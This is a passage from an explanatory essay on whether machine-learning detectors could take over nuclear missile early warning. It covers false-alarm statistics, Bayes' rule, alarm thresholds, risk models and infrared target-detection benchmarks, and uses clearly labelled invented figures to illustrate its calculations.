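Sankaran does not discuss the rule's main drawback, which is that a program that can persuade leaders to dismiss a false alarm can also persuade them to dismiss a true one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the existing system detects 99 of every 100 real attacks and that the program wrongly persuades leaders to dismiss 5 per cent of true alarms. The combined system would catch only about 94 attacks in 100 (0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94), so misses would rise from one in 100 to about six. Many people might accept the extra misses if the program also exposed nine in ten false alarms.

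An AI would be hard to train to detect a nuclear missile attack because every past warning of one has been false. A program that always answered "false alarm" would have a perfect record on those warnings. Its developers would have to add simulated attacks to the training data, and these might not resemble a real one. An enemy could also exploit what the program had learned. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. If the program classified small launches as false alarms for that reason, an enemy who knew this could begin its attack with five missiles.

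The danger is greatest if the program has a veto. It is smaller if leaders consider the program's reasoning alongside the radar data and the crew's opinion, although frightened people may be especially ready to believe good news from a machine. The harm from a missed attack also depends on whether the country can still retaliate after the first explosions. If it can, it would lose some weapons and the chance to shelter people by dismissing a true alarm. If it cannot, the same mistake could leave it unable to respond at all.

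### A number in place of a rule about people

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that requiring human control creates a false sense of security, because operators may trust the software too much or too little, and an error can spread through several systems before anyone notices it. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI also points out, in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), that governments have not agreed on what "human-in-the-loop" means. Saltini and Pan propose that governments instead agree to keep risk below a set maximum, such as a 1 in 10 million chance of accidental nuclear launch per year.

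They take the method from civil nuclear power. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of fewer than one reactor accident releasing large amounts of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. In this approach, the regulator specifies the result and lets engineers choose the means. The commission illustrates this with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically.

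Engineers could test a warning system against such a limit by drawing an event tree. They would start with a fault, such as software reporting missiles that do not exist, and estimate the chance that each later safeguard fails to stop it. They would multiply these chances by the frequency of the fault to get the risk from that fault, then add the risks from all faults to get the total.

Saltini and Pan provide no figures for their example, but invented ones show how the calculation works. Suppose that:

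- the software reports a phantom attack once every ten years;
- backup systems fail to correct it one time in 100;
- crews who check the source data fail to notice one time in 100;
- a president who hears of the attack orders a launch one time in 100.

The annual risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million, which is at the limit. If the software had sole responsibility, no backup systems or crews would catch its errors. Assuming the president was still as likely to act on a false alarm, the software would have to report a phantom attack no more than once in 100,000 years to stay within the limit. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by observing the software in operation.

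In principle, a numerical standard would permit sole responsibility if the machine were good enough. Saltini and Pan still want layers of redundant safeguards, because such calculations account poorly for human and organisational failures. The multiplication will also greatly understate the risk if the backup systems and the crew rely on the same corrupted data, because they will then tend to fail together. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or may decide that even 1 in 10 million is too high. They think trying to quantify it would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

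Another gap in their proposed limit is that it counts accidental launches but not missed attacks, so a detector that never reported anything would easily pass. A numerical standard for detection would need a separate limit on misses. Horowitz and colleagues call the wider problem the "always-never dilemma", meaning that nuclear forces must always be ready to launch when ordered and must never launch by accident. They cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who considers it effectively impossible to guarantee both.

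### Keeping learned systems out

Saltini takes a stricter position in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a think tank. She calls for a moratorium on neural networks, the software behind most modern machine learning, in critical NC3 systems until the technology is "fully explainable". She imagines a false detection that nobody can trace to a definite cause, though some people blame a routine submarine drill combined with unusual atmospheric conditions. If engineers cannot find out why a detector raised a false alarm, they cannot be sure they have prevented the next one.

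This is hard to reconcile with her article with Pan, which criticises bans on types of AI because a ban does not guarantee a low risk. The two positions are consistent if the moratorium lasts only until someone can calculate the risk. A permanent moratorium is harder to justify, because it would keep older software that has a record of false alarms and exclude a learned detector even if tests showed that the detector made a crew more accurate. Large neural networks may also never become fully explainable.

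A later brief from the European Leadership Network (2025) is less strict. It accepts that cautious use of AI could improve intelligence collection and awareness of a developing situation, but warns that unreliable, opaque and hackable systems pose grave risks.

A moratorium would also be hard to enforce. Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson, in another background paper for the 2025 workshop, warn that AI may enter core nuclear systems by default as ordinary computing comes to depend on it. Officials would have to inspect the software they bought for AI, as well as refuse projects labeled as AI. Even if the moratorium were well enforced, a president would still have only minutes to act on a warning from older systems.

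### Waiting for proof of an attack

Sankaran quotes the strategist Fred Iklé, who said that anyone promising a "totally reliable and safe" way to launch on warning was a fool. If Iklé was right, a better detector can reduce the danger but not eliminate it, and the remedy is to stop relying on warning when deciding whether to retaliate.

Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT add in *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, that satellites and radars can show that a missile is coming, but not whether it carries an armed nuclear warhead. Better software would not help, because the sensors do not collect the information it would need. For example, Russia has tested missiles from Dombarovsky, where it also keeps some operational missiles in silos, so a missile launched from there by accident might be unarmed. Montoya and Kemp conclude that the United States should wait until its sensors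 detect a nuclear explosion.

Their point about warheads is most persuasive when a warning shows one or a few missiles. Nobody would mistake hundreds of real missiles for a test, so when a warning shows hundreds, the main doubt is whether the missiles exist.

The Carnegie Endowment (2019) sets out four outcomes, since a warning can be true or false and a president can launch at once or hold back. Holding back after a false warning is only a close call. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the two worst outcomes, which are failing to respond to a real attack and responding irreversibly to a false one. Launch under attack forces the president to risk one of these before knowing whether the warning is true.

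Falcone and colleagues support a policy called "decide under attack", first proposed by Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD. After a warning, the president could order some or all nuclear forces to prepare for a delayed strike. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would still carry it out if a real attack killed the president or cut communications. The president could ready submarines and land-based missiles but keep bombers on the ground, which would reduce the risk of escalation if the warning was false.

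The policy would also change a warning crew's work. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant at Buckley in 2028 who has less than two minutes to report and can no longer see the raw data behind the software's assessment. Under a launch-under-attack policy, he might not be able to correct a mistake in his first report in time. With a delayed order, he could report immediately and keep checking. The delay would also help against deception, because anyone faking an attack would have to keep it up for longer.

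But a delayed order takes effect unless someone cancels it, so a false alarm followed by a communications failure could cause a launch. Falcone and colleagues concede that an enemy might fake an attack on several systems and then disrupt communications. They reply that alternative channels would still be available, because there would have been no real attack to destroy them. This is more reassuring about an ordinary fault than about a capable saboteur. Waiting for an explosion before giving any order avoids the problem, but it requires someone with the authority to give the order to survive.

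### What would survive the wait

Adam Lowther, who proposed the automated "dead hand" with McGiffin, and Air Force officer Derek Williams replied to Montoya and Kemp in *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks. They argue that launch under attack is valuable mainly as a deterrent, because an attacker cannot know whether its warheads will hit empty silos. Without that uncertainty, they say, Russia could fire one wave of missiles, use satellites to find the surviving silos, and then fire another.

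This plan would work only if American missiles stayed in their silos after the first explosions. Lowther and Williams expect them to stay there because they believe that taking the missiles off alert is the only way the United States could show it is committed to waiting. Under Falcone and colleagues' proposal, the missiles would remain ready and could launch before a second wave arrived.

Montoya and Kemp also estimate how many missiles would survive the first wave. They simulated four Russian attacks on 400 American silos, 10,000 times each. They assumed that every Russian weapon worked and that no explosion disturbed another incoming warhead, which exaggerates the damage. About 205 American missiles survived when Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, and about 102 survived when it used all its deployed ballistic missiles.

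They argue that even 102 surviving missiles would be enough. Before an attack, the United States would need about 300 of its missiles to cover Russia's nuclear forces, leaving 100 for other targets. After an all-out attack, Russia's silos would be empty, so the 102 survivors could cover those other targets. They also treat Russia's bomber bases as empty, although the simulated attack used only ballistic missiles. Under their assumptions, covering the three bomber bases would take 12 more warheads, which submarines could supply.

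A larger Russian arsenal would be a more serious problem. Lowther and Williams feared that Russia would break out of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian deployed strategic weapons. The treaty has since expired, so the simulations are less reassuring than they were in 2023.

Submarines are the strongest answer to this worry. Montoya and Kemp count about 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles and hundreds more that bombers could deliver. Lowther and Williams respond that conventional cruise missiles could destroy submarines in port and bombers on the ground. They also expect better computing and underwater drones to make submarines harder to hide. In the 2025 workshop papers, Wolfsthal imagines China using AI models of the ocean to help large numbers of drones find American submarines. AI could therefore make waiting more dangerous even if it had no role in early warning.

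Lowther and Williams accept that submarines are survivable once they reach their deep-ocean patrol areas. Montoya and Kemp saw no evidence that this was changing, and noted that the government could bring back launch under attack if it did. For now, the United States could almost certainly retaliate even if it did not act on warning. It is harder to say how much retaliation an enemy must expect before it is deterred.

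Retaliating after an attack, rather than on warning, would also require someone to survive to give the order. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) proposes abolishing launch on warning, reorganising the chain of command and building a command system that could keep working after an attack. Such preparations can carry their own risks. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1958 that the United States needed a secure ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Narang and Sagan recall in *The Fragile Balance of Terror* that he warned this strategy would make "the accident problem" worse.

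Waiting is also easier for some countries than for others, and those least able to wait may be the most tempted by fast automated warning. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments that doubt their ability to retaliate to accept riskier forms of automation, including automated early warning. Some experts at the 2025 workshop thought that China was enlarging its arsenal because it feared for its forces' survival. China's submarines are also relatively noisy and easy to find.

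A country that can wait would still use early warning to move its leaders to safety and get its bombers into the air. But false alarms would be less dangerous and saving a few minutes would matter less, so it would have little reason to give an AI sole responsibility. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing proposed AI systems with changes in doctrine that might bring the same benefits at lower risk. Participants in its 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American method for making that comparison.

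Lowther and Williams and their opponents all compare nuclear safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only if holes in all the slices line up. Lowther and Williams stress, much as Chambers and colleagues do, that another safeguard stopped each past error. Falcone and colleagues reply that time pressure encourages people to trust the warning system too much, which makes the holes more likely to line up. Neither view supports relying on a detector alone. Lowther and Williams even defend the present system by arguing that its safety never depends on "a single point of failure".

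### Four disputes of fact

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how many missed attacks a country should risk to avoid one mistaken launch. The rest depends largely on four questions of fact:

1. How common would false alarms be, and how much would one alarm prove? An AI working alone would need an extremely low rate. Supporters of waiting think that even a low rate is too high if the response is irreversible.
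2. Can a learned detector cope with unfamiliar events? It would have to recognise an attack unlike any in its training data, and also avoid mistaking some new natural event or malfunction for one.
3. How independent are the different channels? This matters most to supporters of a shared role, since one fault or one enemy action might mislead them all.
4. What does human judgment add? Crews may catch errors that software cannot, or they may simply approve its verdict. If they rarely improve on the machine's answer, only the case for a second kind of sensor would remain.

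## How common false alarms are, and how much an alarm proves

The fullest public count of American missile warnings is more than forty years old. In her master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), Navy lieutenant Barbara Marsh took it from a letter that the Air Force's space command had written the year before. Six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980 had prompted her to ask how likely an accidental nuclear war was.

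### Seven years of conferences

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

Routine conferences dealt with things like odd or conflicting data after engineers moved or reconfigured a sensor. Marsh leaves them out of her analysis.

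The conferences on possible threats are closer to what most people would call an alarm. Duty officers at any of four command posts could call a conference if their equipment indicated a possible attack. NORAD's staff then telephoned the sensor sites to ask whether the launch appeared on their screens too. Other officers checked whether the object was one of more than 4,000 already in space, whether the sun was unusually active, and whether there was an explanation in the intelligence. Many conferences ended when someone found a harmless cause, such as reflected sunlight.

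If the threat still looked real, NORAD's commander called a threat assessment conference. This brought in senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could prepare bombers for take-off. A missile attack conference would then have brought in the president, but by 1985 nobody had called one. Over seven years, officers evaluated 999 possible threats, took six to a threat assessment conference and took none to the president.

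The false alarm rate therefore depends on which conferences one counts. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, of Illinois State University, counted every conference on a possible threat and concluded that false alarms were becoming more frequent and more dangerous. Marsh counted only the six threat assessment conferences and got a rate of about one a year. Her count is better for estimating how often an error came near the country's leaders, but the broader count is closer to the workload that an AI with sole responsibility would take over. The count was as low as six because software, telephone calls and human judgment worked together, and a machine working alone would have to sort the other 993 events correctly.

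The trends in the table are also hard to interpret. Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold, but Marsh attributes this to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules from the Joint Chiefs about when to hold a conference. The zeros after 1980 may partly reflect a change of procedure. In all six cases that reached a threat assessment conference, the sensor sites had no sign of a launch. By 1985, NORAD's commander would probably have looked for a fault in his own computers instead of going on to a conference. The same fault could therefore have counted as a serious false alarm in 1980 but not in 1983.

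No comparable recent figures are public. NORAD has chosen not to release its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, according to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). Hayes finds no current equivalent of Marsh's table either, although the sensors now register far more launches, aircraft and objects in space than they did then. The present rate could be much lower than in 1980 because the equipment is better, or higher because there is more to misread, and outsiders cannot tell which.

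### A real rocket and a wrong conclusion

A false alarm can come from misinterpreting a correct detection. In 1995 a Russian radar picked up a scientific rocket launched from Norway, and people thought it might be a missile. Barrett explains in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for RAND, that the rocket apparently resembled a submarine-launched missile.

Even a single missile could begin a nuclear war, because an attacker could use it to prevent the victim from responding to a larger attack. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronics and communications over a wide area. According to Barrett, fear of such a pulse was apparently why one rocket got such high-level attention.

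People disagree about how far the incident went. Barrett and his co-authors treat it as roughly equivalent to an American missile attack conference, at which Russian leaders considered a nuclear response and decided against it. As of 2013, they knew of no other case in which an American or Russian leader had explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a warning, but this does not show that a launch was likely. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) list the rocket among 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but they decline to judge how close any of them came. They cite the disagreement between Patricia Lewis and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close, and Bruno Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that none had since the Second World War.

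In STRATCOM's terms, the Russian system succeeded at detection but had trouble with discrimination. An AI that detected every real launch and nothing else would still have reported the Norwegian rocket. To prevent the scare, it would also have had to recognise that the rocket was harmless, perhaps from information the radar did not supply, such as a notice of the launch. A second kind of sensor might not have shown that the rocket was harmless, since a satellite can also detect a real rocket.

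Similar cases could happen again. Barrett discusses American proposals to put conventional warheads on long-range missiles that normally carry nuclear ones. If one were launched, Russian sensors might correctly show a single missile on a path that would miss Russia, but Russian leaders might still fear an electromagnetic pulse.

### Where to set the alarm

A detector scores each event by how closely it resembles an attack, and reports an attack if the score is above a threshold. The potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated", according to STRATCOM's instruction, but staff can adjust it by moving the threshold. Some harmless events look very much like attacks, and some attacks may look harmless, so the two groups' scores overlap and no threshold separates them perfectly.

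Suppose, with invented figures, that scores run from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 60, the detector catches 99 of every 100 attacks and raises ten false alarms a year. With the threshold at 90, it catches 90 of every 100 attacks and raises one false alarm every ten years. The detector is the same in both cases, but whoever raised the threshold chose to accept more missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms.

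Another sensor, a few more seconds of observation or better software can reduce both misses and false alarms by separating attacks from harmless events more clearly. Marsh writes that nobody can reduce one of these errors without increasing the other, but this is true only of a particular detector with a fixed amount of evidence. Supporters of AI hope a learned detector would reduce both. To show that it had, they would need to report misses and false alarms together, because a developer can make a program catch more attacks just by lowering its alarm threshold, which also causes more false alarms.

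The best threshold also depends on what people will do after an alarm. Suppose acting on a false alarm would be *k* times as harmful as failing to act on a true one. Acting then makes sense only if the probability of an attack is greater than *k* / (*k* + 1). If the two errors are equally bad, the probability must be above 50 per cent. If a mistaken nuclear launch is nine times as bad as a failure to retaliate, it must be above 90 per cent. But if waking some officers needlessly is only a hundredth as bad as failing to wake them during an attack, a probability of 1 per cent is enough to justify waking them.

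The American conferences apply this principle roughly, because officers need little evidence to begin the first conference and much more to call the president. An AI that reported only "attack" or "no attack" would use one threshold for every purpose. If its engineers set the threshold low enough to warn bomber crews early, the president would receive too many false alarms. If they set it high enough for a decision about nuclear retaliation, the bomber crews might get the warning too late. A detector that reported a probability would avoid this problem if the probability was accurate.

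### What one alarm proves

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it reports an attack. This happens when attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows by how much. For a single detector it gives:

probability that an alarm is true = true alarms per year ÷ (true alarms per year + false alarms per year)

The following figures are assumptions chosen to illustrate the rule, since nobody knows the real ones:

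- real attacks occur at a rate of 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years;
- the detector catches 99 per cent of them;
- it raises 0.1 serious false alarms a year, or one in ten years.

The detector then produces 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 true alarms a year. The probability that any one alarm is true is 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.1), or about 1 per cent. About 99 per cent of alarms are false, even though the detector misses only one attack in 100.

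Reducing false alarms helps far more than making the detector more sensitive. Even if the detector caught every attack, the probability that an alarm was true would still be about 1 per cent. If engineers cut false alarms a hundredfold, to one in 1,000 years, the probability would rise to about 50 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would require no more than one false alarm in 100,000 years.

The assumed rate of 0.1 false alarms a year is only a tenth of Marsh's estimate of one a year. At her rate, the probability that an alarm is true would be about 0.1 per cent.

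The assumed rate of attack matters just as much, and nobody can measure it. The table shows the probability that an alarm is true for several combinations, with the detection rate still at 99 per cent.

| False alarms | One attack in 10,000 years | One attack in 1,000 years | One attack in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| One in 100 years | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| One in 1,000 years | 9% | 50% | 91% |
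| One in 100,000 years | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

Two experts who agree completely about a detector's performance could therefore disagree about whether to believe its alarms. If one thinks an attack is a once-in-a-century event, they would put the chance that an alarm from a detector in the third row is real at 91 per cent. The other, who thinks an attack is a hundred times less likely, would put it at 9 per cent.

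The calculation treats all alarms alike, but real officers would ask how many missiles there were, where they came from and whether the signal lasted. Marsh observes that a very large launch is easier to classify as an attack than a single missile. And if the system predicted an impact within ten minutes and fifteen have passed without one, there was probably no missile. But officers who receive only the system's conclusion have to judge it by the average reliability of its alarms.

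Bayes' rule also explains why it is often reasonable to disbelieve an alarm. Countries rarely launch nuclear attacks, so in calm times an officer is right to start from the view that an alarm is probably false, as Petrov did in 1983. A learned detector must also account for how rare attacks are. If its developers train it on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and do not correct for this, it will greatly overestimate the probability of an attack, because harmless events are far more common in reality.

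### The same alarm in a crisis

An attack is more likely than usual during a crisis, so an alarm is more likely to be true. Suppose, again with assumed figures, that there is a 1 per cent chance of attack during a 30-day crisis. The detector still raises false alarms at a rate of 0.1 a year, or about 0.008 in 30 days. An alarm during the crisis then has about a 55 per cent chance of being true. In an ordinary month, an alarm from the same detector, triggered by the same signal, would have only a 1 per cent chance.

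If the estimate of the danger is correct, leaders are right to believe an alarm more during the crisis. On these figures, the detector is about as likely to raise a false alarm then as in any other month, but a false alarm is more dangerous because leaders no longer have the doubt that would normally protect against it.

Leaders may also misjudge the crisis. Barrett warns of one-sided crises, such as the one in 1983 when Soviet leaders briefly thought a NATO exercise might be cover for a nuclear strike. In such a case, leaders who feared an attack might think an alarm had a 55 per cent chance of being true. If the other side was no more likely to attack than usual, the correct figure would still be 1 per cent. The mistake would come from the political estimate that people combined with the machine's report, since the machine's error rate would be unchanged.

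American procedure has taken political tension into account, though crudely. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, the intelligence could already be positive, so a false alarm from one sensor might supply the second sign. Blair also reports that NORAD considered treating an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

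A country has good reason to consider intelligence that an enemy may be preparing to attack, but such intelligence is not evidence that missiles are in the air. Treating it as equal to a radar reading lowers the standard of proof when a mistake would do the most harm. Russian practice may have a similar weakness. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that in a crisis Russia might rely less on satellites and accept a warning from radar alone, though perhaps with stricter criteria for identifying the target.

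In peacetime, STRATCOM's theatre warning crews must take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. Hayes notes that the site commander may reduce this to one action during a crisis or war. This saves time for troops who may be under fire but makes an accidental report more likely.

The developers of an AI with sole responsibility for detection could leave political information out, so that its reports meant the same thing at all times, but leaders would then have to decide for themselves how much more to believe an alarm during a crisis. Or the developers could include the information, but then a mistaken belief about the enemy could raise the AI's estimate of the chance of an attack without anyone noticing. A report that listed the sensor evidence and the political estimate separately would let leaders see which had changed.

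### From false alarms to an annual risk of war

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how often false alarms would lead the United States or Russia to launch nuclear missiles, believing it was under attack. They began with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. In the diagram, "AND" joins conditions that must all occur, while "OR" joins alternative routes to the same result.

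In their tree, a mistaken launch requires a false alarm, officers who take it to the president or the Russian equivalent, and a leader who orders a launch. The alarm can occur in calm times or during a crisis, and its cause can be an ordinary error or a terrorist nuclear attack that looks like an attack by the other country. In a crisis, a mistaken launch can also start with a minor alarm that becomes serious because nobody can explain it before the leader has to decide.

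They then estimated how often each event would occur by treating false alarms as a Poisson process, in which alarms arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and independently of one another. If mistaken launches occur at an average rate of *x* a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−*x*). To find *x*, they multiplied along each route and added the results, as in the calculation that Saltini and Pan propose.

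The crisis route depends heavily on how long it takes to explain an alarm. Barrett and colleagues assume that this time also varies at random, and that its average is between one and six minutes, most likely 3.5. If the average is *y* minutes and the leader has *w* minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). For an American president in a crisis, their most likely values of *w* are about 20 minutes for a land-based missile and just over three for a submarine missile. With an average of 3.5 minutes, about 0.3 per cent of alarms about land-based missiles would remain unexplained at the deadline, compared with about 40 per cent of alarms about submarine missiles.

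This part of the model suggests that AI could help. If software reduced the average time for explaining an alarm from 3.5 minutes to one, the 40 per cent would fall to about 4 per cent. The software would be helping the crew find the fault, so it would not need sole responsibility. However, the calculation assumes that every explanation is correct, so it does not count attacks that the software wrongly explains away.

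Barrett and colleagues took the rate of false alarms from Marsh's figures for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that Russia's rate was similar. They set the most likely rate of serious crises at one every 50 years and assumed that each would last 13 to 30 days. Many of these numbers were uncertain, so they gave each a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values.

| | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
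|---|---|---|
| Median annual probability | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Mean annual probability | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Range covering 90 per cent of results | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

If leaders might launch at any time, the median risk is just under 1 per cent a year. Crises account for about half of the mean risk, although the average input values imply that the two countries would spend only about 14 hours a year in crisis.

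The range of results is more informative than the median. The main range runs from about one mistaken launch in 5,000 years to one in 14 years, a factor of 350. The historical record cannot narrow it much. Barrett and colleagues calculate that the 37 years without such a war, from 1975 to 2012, statistically rule out only an annual probability above 8 per cent.

### Why the range is so wide

The model's main weakness is that it depends on how leaders would respond to a convincing false alarm, and there is almost no evidence about that. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues had one case, the Norwegian rocket, in which nobody launched. They used a standard statistical method that starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then adjusts for the evidence. After one case without a launch, the average estimate of the probability of a launch is still one in three. For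 a crisis they had no cases, so the average is one in two.

The method gives these figures when there is hardly any information, so they don't mean that a president would launch in a third or half of such cases. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the method can overestimate some probabilities. The estimated risk of war is proportional to these figures, so better sensor data alone could not make that estimate precise.

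Barrett and colleagues point out that, under the same method, the calculated risk does not fall in proportion to the number of false alarms, because fewer alarms also provide less evidence that officers stop them. No American threat assessment conference has led to a missile attack conference, and the more such conferences there have been, the stronger that evidence is. After 100 with no failures, the method gives an average failure rate of one in 102. After only ten, it gives one in 12. Cutting alarms tenfold would therefore do little to reduce the calculated number that get through, because the estimated failure rate would be higher. Having fewer alarms would not make real officers worse at their jobs, although they might get less practice.

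The model also does not match its data. Barrett and colleagues describe a threat assessment conference as following confirmation by a second kind of sensor, but Marsh reports that in all six cases the sensor sites had no indication of a launch. The six were failures in processing or communication, so treating them as false alarms that both satellites and radars had confirmed could make the risk look too high. But Barrett and colleagues warn that the model omits many ways the system could fail, which could make the risk look too low.

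Two of the three researchers were more cautious when they revisited the subject in 2018. Baum and colleagues set out 14 routes to nuclear war but gave no probabilities, because that would have required "considerable guesswork". Leaving out probabilities seems the better choice for the total risk, but the earlier model is more useful for comparing changes to the system. In that model, moving both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts lowers the median risk from 0.009 to 0.003. The size of the reduction is uncertain, but the reason for it is clear: officers would have more time to explain a false alarm.

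### What would show that a machine does better

An evaluator would need a current version of Marsh's table before comparing a learned detector with the present system. The table should show how many events reached each stage, what caused them, which check stopped them and how long that took. Its definitions would have to stay the same from year to year so that a change of procedure is not mistaken for an improvement.

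The evaluator could then run the new detector alongside the present system, on the same live data but without sending its reports to commanders. The evaluator would have to record every disagreement between the two. Detector alarms that the crew rejected would show what the crew adds, while cases in which only the crew was misled would count in the detector's favour. The evaluator would also need to report results for crises separately, because good performance in quiet years might not carry over to them.

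Testing whether the detector catches launches might take only a few weeks, since crews at Buckley see at least six missiles even on a quiet shift. If it registered 300 real launches in a row without missing one, the evaluator could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least about 99 per cent of launches of that kind. This would not show that the detector can distinguish an attack from a test launch.

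Rare false alarms would take much longer to measure. If they arrive at random and the detector raises none in *T* years, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*T* a year. Thirty years without a false alarm would show that the rate was below 0.1 a year, the figure in the first Bayes example. It would take 3,000 years to show that the rate was below 0.001, at which an alarm would be true about half the time under the same assumptions. Running many copies of the program would not shorten this, because they would all receive the same data and tend to make the same mistakes.

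Engineers could save time by testing the detector on old sensor recordings, if the military has kept them. Thirty years of complete recordings would test it nearly as well as thirty years of live operation, provided nobody had trained the detector on them. The recordings would need to include ordinary days as well as famous false alarms, because a program can learn to reject every past error and still raise new ones. Even a complete archive going back to 1970, when the first Defense Support Program satellite was launched, would cover less than 60 years. At best, that could show that the false alarm rate is below about one in 20 years.

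## Whether a trained detector can recognise an attack it has never seen

Developers can train a detector on recordings of thousands of test launches, space launches and missiles fired in war, but not on a large nuclear attack. They have to hope that what it learns from these launches will also apply to such an attack.

### From pixels to an alarm

An infrared satellite produces a stream of images, each a grid of numbers recording how much heat reached each pixel. A launch may cover only a few pixels. The detector compares each pixel with those around it, using many layers of sums whose weights its developers set during training. It then scores each pixel from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles the targets in the training data.

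The program keeps the pixels that score above a threshold, joins neighbouring ones into objects and follows those objects from image to image. A plume lasts for minutes and moves, whereas a glint usually does not. A final stage scores all the tracks together and raises an alarm if the score is high enough. Radar data go through similar steps, but the numbers describe the distance, direction and speed of echoes.

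Some of these stages depend on examples more than others. Developers have plenty of launches they can use to train a program to find a plume, but no nuclear attack they can use to train it to recognise one as a whole. Predicting where a ballistic missile will land requires no examples, because a computer can calculate it from the laws of motion, as the BMEWS computers did in the 1960s. A cautious designer might therefore use machine learning only to find and follow the plumes. An unfamiliar event could then disrupt less of the system, although the calculation would still be wrong if the program had missed a missile or reported one that wasn't there.

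### What the published tests measured

Armed forces rarely publish test results for warning systems, so the nearest public evidence comes from research on infrared small target detection, the task of finding warm objects that cover a few pixels of a cluttered image. The survey *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists military uses, autonomous driving and environmental monitoring among its applications.

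Recent programs find most of their targets. *From Points to Targets* (2026) describes one trained on images in which each target was labelled with a single point. On a simulated test set called NUDT-SIRST, it found 98.6 per cent of the targets that covered ten pixels or fewer, and more than 96.6 per cent of the targets in each of two groups with weak signals. For two sets of real images, the paper also reports a harder measure, the share of images in which the program found every target. The new method raised this share from about 86 per cent on both sets to 93.5 per cent on one and 91.4 per cent on the other, so about one image in 15 in the first set and one in 12 in the second still had a missed target. Missing one missile would matter far more if a submarine had fired only one than if it were part of a salvo of hundreds.

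The false alarm rates in this field are hard to apply to early warning, because researchers usually count the share of pixels that a program wrongly marks. An image of 256 by 256 pixels, a common size in these tests, has about 65,500 pixels, so a rate of one in a million would produce a false one in roughly every fifteenth image. If a sensor took one such image every ten seconds, the program would mark more than 500 false pixels a day. Following objects over time would remove most of them, but nobody can tell from the pixel rate how many would still lead to a false report of attack.

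The test sets are also small. *Na-IRSTD* (2026) lists 300 test images for NUDT-SIRST and 535 for a real set called SIRSTAUG, whose average target covers 83 pixels. The researchers thought that existing sets contained too many medium-sized targets, so they assembled a harder set of 294 real and simulated images, with an average target of 7.5 pixels. Its backgrounds are sea, fields, mountains, cities and cloud. For *SWAN* (2025), another group merged two well-known sets of real images, corrected faulty labels and removed unsuitable images, leaving 1,200. All these sets show small targets in general, so success on them is only indirect evidence about missile plumes seen from geosynchronous orbit.

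A better test of how a program handles unfamiliar conditions is to train it on one dataset and try it on another. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) analyses the errors that programs make in such tests. The researchers also created crowded scenes by pasting copies of targets at random into existing test images. A large missile attack would also be crowded, but its missiles would rise from particular places and follow particular paths, unlike randomly pasted targets.

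The closest civilian parallel may be the detection of wildfires from orbit. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes a program of less than a megabyte, small enough to run on a satellite. The program first learned what the Earth normally looks like by filling in hidden parts of infrared images, and only then was it trained to detect fires. Because very few pixels contain fires, the researchers tested it on the full range of images instead of a set with equal numbers of fires and harmless scenes. Developers of a missile detector could copy both methods, but they would lack the ample supply of real examples that wildfire researchers have because fires burn somewhere every day.

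### Plenty of launches, no attack

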